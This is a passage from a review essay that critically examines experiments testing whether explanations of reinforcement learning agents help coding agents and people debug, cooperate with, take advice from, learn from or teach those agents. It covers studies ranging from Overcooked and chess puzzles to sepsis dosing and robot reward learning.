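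In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in explanations of reinforcement learning failures. They collected 44 failed landings in LunarLander and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain each one. When they disguised the game by deleting its name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe the spacecraft, the explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct.

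The drop in accuracy could mean that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had been relying on memory, but deleting the name also removes useful context, and the reversed numbers may be harder to read. The differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that their changes didn't disguise such a famous game well enough. GPT-5 also scored all the explanations, including its own, though one of the researchers checked its scores by hand and found them mostly reliable. The explanations of the disguised game were at least as helpful and concise as before, so a reader could easily have missed the loss of accuracy.

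Rachum and colleagues plan to check whether the coder can identify each bug from a description alone, before it has access to the environment. They also plan to combine faults in new ways and repeat the benchmark with other model families. Measuring lift also helps, since memory of a bug should raise the baseline and explanation scores together. But that memory can raise both scores so high that it leaves no room for improvement. Lift also doesn't correct for memory of the XRL method. A coder's training data probably includes a good deal about HIGHLIGHTS, which dates from 2018, and nothing about a method published last month, so the older method could score higher just because the coder has learned how to use it.

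### Separating the method from its package

The inventors of a method could raise its EvalXRL score by improving its documentation, but more documentation doesn't always help. When Suntharamoorthy and colleagues added the game's full documentation to their prompts, the explanations became less concise and followed the instructions less closely, while their correctness changed little overall. The planned comparison of rich and minimal packages would show how much the amount of documentation affects repairs.

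The papers and code in a package may teach the coder general lessons about debugging, such as examining each part of the reward separately. The baseline coder gets no such material, so part of a method's lift could come from these lessons rather than from any explanation of the agent. Experimenters could test for this with a placebo package, which would contain the same papers and tools but have the tools return results from an unrelated agent. EvalXRL does not currently include this condition. The placebo would work only if the coder couldn't tell that the results were wrong, which is difficult to ensure when it can run the agent itself.

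The program around the language model also affects the score. Rachum and colleagues prefer a bare command line because it adds little of its own. They report that purpose-built tools for viewing and editing files raised success on a set of software repair tasks by about 10 percentage points. Some newer systems let the model write its own tools, so the baseline coder might build something close to a saliency map. That would shrink the measured lift, but it would also suggest that the packaged method wasn't needed.

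### Coding agents as the real users

Rachum and colleagues reply to most of these doubts. They cite a 2020 survey, which found that the main users of explanations in deployed systems were engineers debugging models. Coding agents now do a growing share of that work. If a coding agent is going to repair the reinforcement learning agent anyway, the coding agent is the user, and the test doesn't need to predict how well a person would do.

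This is a good argument for running the benchmark, but it limits what the results show. A method that helps one model may not help its successor, which might find the same fault without it, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve. Memory also becomes less of a flaw, because a coding agent can use everything it remembers when it does real work. The planted faults would then need to resemble the ones found in that work. Rachum and colleagues admit that theirs leave out many real faults, such as errors in data pipelines and mismatches between the software versions used in training and in deployment.

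To support claims about people, Rachum and colleagues propose a calibration study with about 12 participants who know software engineering. The researchers would interview them about the explanations and use Cohen's kappa to compare the participants' verdicts with the coder's. Participants would do the debugging tests of Gyevnar and Towers, such as predicting the agent's next action, but would not repair anything, because a repair score would depend on both the quality of the explanation and the participant's programming skill.

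The choice undermines the comparison because the coder's verdict would come from a repair and the human verdict from a prediction test. Rachum and colleagues designed EvalXRL because these two kinds of test can give different verdicts. If the verdicts disagreed, nobody could tell whether people and language models read the explanation differently or the tests measured different things. The study would also be imprecise. If the coder and the participants agreed on whether the method helps in 80% of 36 combinations, and chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.34 to 0.86. That interval is compatible with anything from weak to excellent agreement.

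A more direct calibration would have people repair a few of the same agents, some with an explanation and some without. The no-explanation baseline would account for their programming skill, as it does for the coder's. Two or three faults and one explanation method would be enough to start with, provided that the explanations had helped the coder a lot on those faults, because confirming a small improvement would take hundreds of engineers.

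## Do explanations help people act alongside an agent or on its advice?

Developers can study an explanation before they repair an agent, but a teammate has to read it while playing, which takes time away from the task. People who act on an agent's advice usually have longer to think, but a convincing explanation may lead them to accept advice they should have rejected.

### Building a house with a robot

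Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had people build a house in the video game Minecraft with a simulated robot. The robot could collect materials and make some parts, but only the person could build the house. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as a set of small decision trees, so the results concern explanations of agents in general, not of agents trained by reinforcement learning.

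People could see the robot's screen in every condition. One condition showed only the screen, another added a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, and another showed its whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition, with pauses for questions. The phrases and the trees both improved their understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do.

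In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house alone, then three more times with the robot, once in each condition, in random order. The researchers measured how long each team took. They noticed that solo building times fell into two clusters, and labelled the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrases than with the trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no benefit. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. Half of the participants also saw what the robot inferred about their own actions, and experts who saw this were slower than experts who didn't.

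Participants would have done best on a prediction test with the tree, but it did not speed up either group. They also rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, although both ran the same program. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a fairly good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading the tree took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the researchers separated experts from novices after collecting the data, and there were only 13 novices. The tree was also the robot's actual policy, and explanations of neural networks are rarely that accurate.

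### An agent that announces its intentions

Later experiments used learned agents in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and serve it. Each serving earns 20 points, and the kitchens are so cramped that the cooks often block each other.

Fernandes and Sardinha tested an agent with two levels of neural network. A manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker chooses the moves that carry it out. The manager's choice is easy to put into words, so the researchers could generate explanations without building a separate model of the agent.

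In a pilot with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these explanations was overwhelming. The researchers therefore had the agent explain itself only when its intention might matter to its partner, such as when the person was in its way or when it switched to a new subtask. It gave a sentence like "Now I'll serve soup", then waited at least six seconds before the next. Some participants read the sentences at the bottom of the screen, others heard them in a synthetic voice, and a control group played with a silent agent. Everyone played four 80-second sessions in the same kitchen.

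| | No explanation (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Audio (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The two groups with explanations had a combined average of 114 points, compared with 125 for the control group. The difference, about half a serving of soup, was not significant (p = 0.136). The study had adequate power only for large effects, so it cannot show that explanations make no difference. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, which is consistent with considerable harm but not with much immediate benefit.

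The groups with explanations improved by 9.3 points per session and the control group by 4.6 (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, even if they do not raise scores straight away. However, the reported averages and slopes imply that people with explanations started about 18 points behind the control group and finished about 4 points behind. They may have improved faster because they had to get used to explanations that distracted them at first, or because the control group happened to contain better players. Starting everyone with a practice session without explanations would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

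Most participants were experienced gamers, with an average self-rated familiarity of 8.1 out of 10. The lower scores are therefore consistent with the Minecraft result for experts, but neither study shows how a learned agent's explanations would affect novices.

Only one of 13 ratings, the felt bond with the agent, differed significantly between groups after correction for multiple tests. People who heard the agent rated their bond with it lower than people who read the same sentences (p = 0.017) or played with the silent agent (p < 0.001). Workload ratings were similar for text and audio, so the voice did not seem to make the game more demanding.

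Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the way the agent makes decisions. The manager chooses a subtask again at every step of the game, which ran at ten frames a second, and has no plan that commits it to its earlier choice. The agent could therefore announce that it was fetching a dish and turn towards the onions a moment later. One participant in the text group complained that the agent "kept saying it was going to do A" and then did something else. Several others in that group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, whereas the audio messages were hard to miss.

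On this account, the announcements were faithful but still misled people. Each one correctly reported the subtask the manager had chosen at that moment, but a teammate would naturally expect the agent to keep working on that subtask for the next few seconds. The account fits the participants' comments, but the experiment did not test it directly. The audio group had only ten people, and the synthetic voice varied with the browser, so some participants may have just disliked the voice. A better test would use the same voice with two agents, one that finishes the subtasks it announces and one that often abandons them.

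### Showing the agent's next moves

A teammate may find a forecast of the agent's behaviour more useful than a report of its current intention. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions from the previous ten steps. The network learned from recordings of the agent playing with a copy of itself and with other programs, so it needed no access to the agent's policy. During play, the forecasts appeared as arrows and icons on the kitchen floor at the agent's likely positions.

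The researchers assigned each of 87 people to play with these forecasts, with random ones, or with none. The random forecasts were a placebo, and participants did not know they were random. Everyone played in five kitchens with each of two learned agents. One agent had trained by playing with itself and tended to ignore its partner's needs, while the other had trained with a variety of partners and was more cooperative.

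Teams with the trained forecasts earned significantly more in four of the five kitchens, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Random forecasts did not help, so the benefit did not come from just seeing arrows. In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed. Most teams found this arrangement themselves, which left little for the forecasts to improve.

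The forecasts helped although they were often wrong. When the agents played with people, between 60% and 87% of the predicted actions were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen. Accuracy was lower with people than with computer partners in seven of the ten combinations, possibly because people behaved in ways that were not in the network's training data.

The overall tests treat 430 episodes with each agent as independent, although each person contributed about five of them, so their p-values are too small. The comparisons within a single kitchen are less affected by this problem, because each person played there only once with each agent. Participants felt better able to anticipate the agent when they had the trained forecasts, but their ratings of the team's efficiency did not fully reflect the higher rewards.

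This study provides stronger evidence than either of the earlier experiments because it used learned agents, a no-explanation baseline, a placebo and several kitchens. But the arrows show what the agent will do without explaining why. They would be useless in a test of next-action prediction because they contain the answer, though a cook needs that information to keep out of the agent's way. The result therefore supports showing users an agent's behaviour in advance, but does not show whether adding reasons would help further.

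We can't conclude from the two Overcooked studies that forecasts work and announcements don't, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Wang and colleagues ran the game at half the speed, with more than twice as many people, and put the information where players were already looking. Fernandes and Sardinha used language, either spoken or shown at the bottom of the screen. Only an experiment that gave both kinds of message about the same agent could separate the effect of the content from that of the display.

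### Solving chess puzzles with saliency maps

In the remaining experiments, people make the final decision themselves, with an agent's help. Gyevnar and Towers cite the chess experiment in *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) as their example of measuring task completion. The experiment tested SARFA, the saliency method that Towers and colleagues later used in Ms. Pac-Man.

SARFA removes one piece at a time from the board and recalculates the value of each move. It converts these values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how far the share of the agent's chosen move falls, written Δp. It also calculates K, which is 1 if the relative values of the other moves stay the same and approaches 0 as they change more. The piece's score is:

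S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose removing a knight lowers the chosen move's share by 0.6. If the removal barely affects the other moves, so that K is 0.9, the knight scores 0.72. If it also changes how the other moves compare with each other, and K drops to 0.2, the knight scores only 0.30. The map should therefore highlight pieces that matter to this move specifically, and leave out a queen whose loss would make every move worse.

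Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players of roughly club standard. Each puzzle came with no map, a SARFA map, or a map from one of two older methods. One was Greydanus and colleagues' method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The other, by Iyer and colleagues, scores each piece by how much the value of the chosen move changes when the piece is removed.

| What players saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
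|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus map | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer map | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

The SARFA maps raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, the Greydanus maps lowered it by about as much, and the Iyer maps lowered it by 32 points. An experiment that compared SARFA only with the older maps would have greatly exaggerated its usefulness. The paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but its table contradicts this. The researchers implemented the Iyer method themselves, so a flaw in their version could account for part of its poor result.

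The paper reports no significance tests. If each condition accounted for a quarter of the 600 answers, SARFA's lead over showing no map would be nearly three standard errors. The true uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests, because answers from the same player or about the same puzzle are related. A benefit is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

It is less clear what the benefit shows. Each puzzle had one correct move, and the maps explained the move chosen by a strong chess program. A good map highlighted the pieces involved in that move, which gave players a hint about the solution. A fair baseline would be another kind of hint, such as naming the piece to move. The program, Stockfish 10, was also not a reinforcement learning agent, since it searches ahead and judges positions with heuristics. Puri and colleagues also produced maps for learned agents in chess, Go and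 Atari games, but did not test whether those maps helped anyone complete a task.

In the 2025 Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people with SARFA maps identified the agent's goal 22.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. This is compatible with the chess result, because SARFA may be useful for finding a move but nearly useless for inferring a goal. The chess players needed to find one move, and the map highlighted the pieces that made it work. The people watching Ms. Pac-Man had to infer a goal that extended over the whole game, and a map of what mattered at one moment did not show why it mattered. The chess players also knew their game well, while the Ms. Pac-Man study recruited people online.

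### Advising doctors on sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. It lowers blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluid and drugs called vasopressors, but they disagree about the right doses. The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends a dose of each treatment.

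*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested how the system influenced 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients on a computer. For some patients, doctors saw only the medical data. For the rest, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for the same case.

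| Added to the medical data | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to prescriptions based on the medical data alone. The AI's recommendations significantly affected both treatments, with or without the explanation, but other doctors' doses did not. The explanation's contribution, the difference between the last two rows, is −5 ml per hour for fluid and zero for the vasopressor. The fluid changes varied widely (standard deviations of 83 and 60 ml per hour), so the explanation could still have a modest effect in either direction.

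The explanation was weak. It listed the five features in which the patient was closest to the average patient in the assigned state, which helps explain why the system assigned that state but not why it recommended one dose over another. Some doctors commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, or that doctors facing a series of demanding cases soon got into the habit of either using or ignoring the explanations.

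Doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, at about 2 out of 5 on average. Their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained recommendations, so asking doctors how useful they found the explanations would not have revealed whose prescriptions the system had influenced.

The experiment measures influence, not the quality of treatment. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, and the researchers counted an increase of 50 ml per hour the same as an equal decrease. A large change could therefore be good or bad for the patient.

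### Following advice more often, or when it is right

Appropriate reliance means accepting an agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, experimenters need to know which recommendations were right, and then record the two acceptance rates separately. Suppose again that an agent is right 80% of the time, that following it earns 10 points when it is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, and that overriding it earns 2:

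| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 70% | 3.4 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3.8 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 70% | 5.8 |

The persuasive explanation makes people follow the agent more often but doesn't help them recognize when it is wrong. It raises their score slightly because this agent is good enough to be worth following blindly. If the agent were right only 60% of the time, the same explanation would lower the average score from −0.8 to −1.6 points. The informative explanation leaves the overall acceptance rate unchanged at 70%, so a study that recorded only that rate would not show that this explanation is the best in the table.

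When the decision is a dose, a change towards the advice can be partial. Researchers then often calculate its influence as:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who first chooses 100 ml per hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 200 has an influence score of 0.5. A useful explanation would lower this score toward 0 for unsafe advice but not for good advice.

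*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) followed up the sepsis experiment, using this measure with 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite with a patient mannequin. The physicians chose doses, saw a recommendation with four explanations beside it, and could then revise their doses. This time the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a learned policy, and made some safe and others unsafe. The explanations imitated types used with reinforcement learning systems, including similar cases from the training data and differences in Q-value.

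If physicians used explanations to check suspicious advice, they should have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to establish a difference. The AI screen as a whole received more fixations with unsafe advice, an average of 962 compared with 704 for safe advice (p = 0.002), but nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong relationship between where the physicians looked and how far the advice influenced them. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people without them would have accepted more unsafe advice.

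*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians in a simulation changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Physicians whose first dose was unusual were not significantly more likely than the others to accept an unsafe recommendation.

Other medical research gives some reason to doubt that explanations protect people from bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues (2023) describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. They also describe a non-medical experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which people moved further towards the AI's answer when it came with an explanation. Good explanations had no more effect than poor ones, as one would expect if the explanations worked by persuasion.

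The widest comparison of explanation types for advice comes from Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 286 people to read short passages and answer multiple-choice questions, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Each person saw either no explanation or one of seven kinds, which included decision trees, counterfactuals, similar cases and the probability of each answer. The researchers prepared the explanations by hand, without a learned policy, and presented them as the agent's own, a technique known as Wizard of Oz. The results therefore concern how people respond to well-made explanations in different formats, and an XRL method might not produce explanations as good.

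Silva and colleagues report that explanations did not change how often people complied with the agent. They contrast this with earlier work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people agreed with a decision-making tool more often when it gave an explanation, even when it was wrong. Unchanged compliance is better than more compliance with wrong answers, but it does not show whether people could better distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

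People who rated the agent as more explainable also answered more questions correctly (p = 0.01). Silva and colleagues did not investigate whether one caused the other. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and completed the explainability survey at the end, so doing well may have led them to rate the explanations more generously.

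## Do explanations help people learn from an agent or teach it?

People who act on an agent's advice have the agent there when they decide. People learning from an agent have to do better after the agent is gone, so an explanation that helps only while it is on the screen has not taught them to do so. People teaching an agent know the goal, which the agent has wrong, so a useful explanation shows them what the agent still needs to learn.

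### Testing people before and after

In a typical experiment on learning, people do the task alone, study the agent with the help of explanations, and then do the task alone again on new cases. The gain is the second score minus the first.

Part of the gain in people's scores after they see explanations comes from practice. Suppose people average 40 points before the explanations and 55 after. If a control group spends the same time playing the game and rises from 40 to 52, the session with the agent raised scores by only 3 points more than practice did.

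A practice-only group shows whether the session is a good use of people's time. A second control group has to watch the same play without explanations to show what the explanations add. If that group rises from 40 to 56, the explanations have lowered people's scores by a point, although the session as a whole still helps more than practice alone.

The first test also makes the comparison more precise. If scores on the two tests correlate at r, adjusting for the first score leaves 1 − r² of the variance in the second. With r = 0.7 this is 51%, so a study needs only about half as many people. Subtracting the first score instead leaves 2(1 − r), or 60% in this example, and increases the variance if r is below 0.5.

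Neither test shows how long the learning lasts. For that, people have to come back and take another test a day or more later.

### Playing better after watching an expert

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether novices could learn two games from a strong reinforcement learning agent. The games were LunarLander and Connect 4, in which players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four. Participants played two practice games and three scored games, watched the agent play, then played three more scored games. The Connect 4 study had 75 participants and the LunarLander study had 105, with 15 in each condition.

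The explanations used concepts that experts had defined in advance, such as blocking an opponent's win. A neural network matched each of the agent's moves with the closest set of concepts, and a template turned those concepts into a sentence. In Connect 4, for example, one sentence was advice to play column 4 because it gives control of the centre and makes three in a row. The network ranked the correct explanation first about 88% of the time in Connect 4 and nearly always in LunarLander.

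The score was the average reward per action:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here N is the number of actions the person took and R is the reward for each. Connect 4 has no standard reward for individual moves, so the researchers set their own. A winning move earned 10 points, blocking a win earned 5, and playing in the centre or making an unblocked three in a row earned 1 each.

| What people saw alongside the agent's play | Change in score, Connect 4 | Change in score, LunarLander |
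|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and its value compared with the alternatives | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| The action and concepts assigned by expert rules | +0.256 | not tested |
| The action and concepts chosen by the network | +0.215 | −0.043 |
| The same, keeping only the critical concepts | not tested | +0.034 |
| The same, grouping repeated steps | not tested | +0.100 |
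| The same, with both changes | not tested | +0.156 |

In Connect 4, people who saw the network's concepts improved significantly more than those who saw no explanation (p < 0.05), only the action (p < 0.05), or the action and its value (p < 0.01). They improved about 1.2 standard deviations more than the group that saw no explanation. This is a large effect, but probably an overestimate because each group had only 15 people.

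For people playing LunarLander, the same kind of explanation was significantly better than no explanation only after the researchers both filtered and grouped its contents (p < 0.05). The full version listed at least three concepts at almost every step, and some hardly ever changed. For example, reducing speed was a valid reason for every action until the landing. The filtered version mentioned a concept only when it was critical, such as the lander's sideways position once it had drifted too far from the centre. Grouping merged repeated steps into one instruction, such as alternating the side engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

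The group without explanations watched the same agent, so it was the right control for measuring what the explanations added. Neither study had a group that only practised. The watchers' scores fell slightly, and we can't tell whether watching a much stronger player confused them or the second set of games was harder. In LunarLander, the starting positions varied from game to game but were the same for every participant, so harder positions in the last three games would have lowered everyone's scores.

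The Connect 4 score is a more serious problem, because it gives points for the same things the explanations mention. A player who loses after ten moves but has blocked one win, played in the centre three times and made two unblocked threes in a row averages 1.0 per move. A player who earns no points until winning on the tenth move also averages 1.0. People who had just read that centre moves and threes in a row are good could therefore raise their scores by making more of them, without winning more often. Das and colleagues report this score but not the number of games people won. Participants played against a well-trained agent, so wins may have been too rare to be a useful measure. This objection applies less to LunarLander, because its points come from the game's existing reward function.

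Participants could not tell whether they had learned anything. Most participants in every condition agreed that their play had improved, even in conditions where average scores fell.

The sentences also describe what a move achieves in the game, not what caused the agent's network to choose it. An instructor could write the same sentence about the same move by a human player. The study is therefore better evidence that labelled examples of good play can teach novices than that people learn from being told how an agent reasons.

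### Strategies and example positions

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) gave people a whole strategy as a flowchart, whereas *State2Explanation* explained one move, or a short run of moves, at a time. Participants guided a monkey up a tree and tried to collect the highest total reward. Twelve positions on the tree had hidden rewards, and looking at each one cost $1. In one version, the three nearest positions had rewards between −4 and 4, the next three between −8 and 8, and the six at the top between −48 and 48.

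In this version, the task mostly requires knowing where to look and when to stop. Someone who looked at the three nearest positions and chose the best would lose about $0.38 on average, because the information costs more than it is worth. Someone who looked at the top positions one at a time and stopped on finding a 48 would earn about $39.70.

The researchers first computed a policy for deciding which positions to look at. An algorithm called AI-Interpret then searched for a short logical rule that reproduced the policy's decisions and earned nearly as much as the policy. If it found none, it set aside the decisions that were hardest to describe and tried again with the rest. The researchers drew the resulting rule as a flowchart.

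They ran an experiment on each of three versions of the game and report that people largely understood the strategies and used them to make better decisions. In a fourth experiment, the flowcharts improved decisions more than conventional training did. This is a demanding comparison, since people would probably receive training if there were no flowchart. But people had the flowcharts to support them while they planned, so the flowcharts would count as teaching only if people kept making better decisions without them.

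Some strategies are hard to put into words. In the chess research that Orgad and colleagues cite as an example of actionable work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's network and taught them through example positions. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity z. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest direction that satisfied

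v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. If the concept was something AlphaZero was trying to avoid, the inequality went the other way. Positions that strongly showed the concept became puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

Before involving people, the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose a version that picked the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned considerably more about a concept from that concept's positions than from random ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a check for novelty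 against human games eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters were then tested, taught and retested in a similar way, and their puzzle solving improved. Only the student network had a control that used random positions. A comparable control for people would be grandmasters who studied random positions with AlphaZero's solutions, but four people are too few to split into two informative groups. The improvement could therefore come partly from practising on unusual positions and seeing very strong moves. The network results make it plausible that the choice of examples mattered, but a network that copies moves may not learn the way a grandmaster does.

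### Remembering a policy the next day

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) included the delayed test that the studies of Connect 4 and LunarLander lacked. Its use of erroneous examples came from school mathematics, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong solution often remember the lesson better.

Participants learned how two simulated robots behave in gridworlds. One was a taxi that delivered a package. It lost 1 point for each action and more for driving through mud, and it earned a reward for passing a recharging station. If avoiding the mud added two steps, the taxi would go around it only if the mud penalty was more than 2 points. Participants had to infer such trade-offs from demonstrations. The other robot could pick up a skateboard to lose fewer points on later moves.

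Everyone saw the same demonstrations and received feedback on practice questions, but the questions differed. The control group drew the path the robot would take on a new map. The self-explanation group drew the path and wrote down their reasons. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, then drew and explained the right path. Narayan based the wrong paths on common errors from an earlier study.

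All 39 participants took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The form of practice had no significant effect on the number of correct paths in either the immediate test (p = 0.528) or the delayed one (p = 0.873). It also had no significant effect on regret, the difference in reward between the participant's path and the best one (p = 0.695 and p = 0.927).

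Narayan nevertheless suggests that writing explanations and correcting errors improve retention, because the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups found more correct paths on the second test than on the first, while the control group found fewer. The differences between the groups' changes were not significant either (p = 0.590 for correct paths and p = 0.234 for regret). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return for the second test, compared with two of 14 in the control group and two of 12 in the erroneous-example group. If people who struggled were less likely to return, the self-explanation group's results would look better than they should.

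The study was too small to show that the methods are equally good. Narayan estimates that it would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The taxi test may also have been too easy, and the skateboard test too hard, for the learners' results to change much.

The test measured whether people could predict the robot's path, but scoring their predictions by regret makes the measure close to a task score, because the correct answer is also the best way to do the robot's job. The groups differed in what learners did with the demonstrations, not in whether the robot gave them an explanation. Because every group saw the demonstrations, the null result provides little evidence about whether demonstrations are useful.

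Narayan also sorted the written reasons by type. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and rewards of features on the map, and they did better than most of the others. Thinking about trade-offs may help, or the people who understood the task may have been better able to describe it in those terms.

### Showing a robot what it has missed

In two studies from 2026, people taught a robot its goal. The robot learned a reward from their demonstrations or choices instead of receiving one from its designers. The explanation described what the robot did not yet know about the goal, not why it took an action.

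In the first study, from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people physically guided a robot arm carrying a mug. They had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Attending to all four requirements at once is hard. If the demonstrations pass the laptop at many distances, the robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the teacher was concentrating on the mug. The paper's algorithm uses this variation to identify features that the demonstrations may not have covered properly.

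Twelve people taught the robot in three conditions, in balanced order. In each condition they gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks, one in which the robot lacked information about the laptop and one in which it lacked information about people:

- Unguided: the robot asked for a demonstration without any further information.
- Rollout: the robot first performed the movement that its current reward favoured, then asked for a demonstration.
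- Explanation: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and calculated a new reward. They took the 20 test movements that this reward ranked highest and scored them on the true goal, as a share of the range of scores across all the test movements. The score rose by 0.021 with explanations but fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 with rollouts. Explanations did significantly better than either of the other conditions (p < 0.001), but the differences were only about 4% of the range.

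However, the algorithm also interpreted the demonstrations differently after an explanation. It models the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where φ is the value of a feature such as distance from the laptop, θ is how much that feature matters to the goal, and β is how much attention the teacher paid to it. When the robot has asked about the laptop, the algorithm gives the laptop a high β and the other features a low one. If the teacher then lets the mug tilt while avoiding the laptop, the algorithm mostly ignores the tilt. Without this adjustment, it would treat the tilt as evidence that keeping the mug upright matters less.

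Merker and colleagues found that without this adjustment, the score in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, about the same as in the other two. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured advantage therefore came from how the algorithm processed the demonstrations, and the study doesn't show that people gave better ones.

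The researchers argue that the adjustment is justified only when the robot has told people where to focus. This is a reasonable defence of the whole system, since the explanation supports the algorithm's assumption about the teacher. But supporting that assumption is different from helping the teacher, and a robot that made the adjustment without giving the explanation might have done nearly as well in this experiment.

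The explanations did affect what people demonstrated. When the robot asked about distance from people, participants' distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as in the unguided condition, presumably because they were paying less attention to the laptop. But their average distance from the object the robot asked about barely changed. The robot had named the feature without making clear what kind of demonstration it needed, so some people moved closer to the object to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could.

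People who saw rollouts often misidentified what the robot was missing. Even so, five of the 12 preferred rollouts, as many as preferred explanations.

### Answering the robot's questions

The second study replaced demonstrations with easier questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, showed another 12 people pairs of simulated movements and asked which they preferred. In each of the four conditions, the robot had one of two priors, and people either saw an explanation or didn't. Each person answered ten questions in each of two tasks under every condition.

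The prior is what the robot believes about the goal before it asks anything. With the uninformed prior, the robot trusted everything in the initial demonstrations, including their misleading parts. With the informed prior, it kept what it had learned about well-covered features, discarded what the demonstrations implied about the poorly covered one, and assumed that irrelevant objects did not matter. In the explanation conditions, the robot also named the poorly covered feature and asked people to focus on it when they compared the movements.

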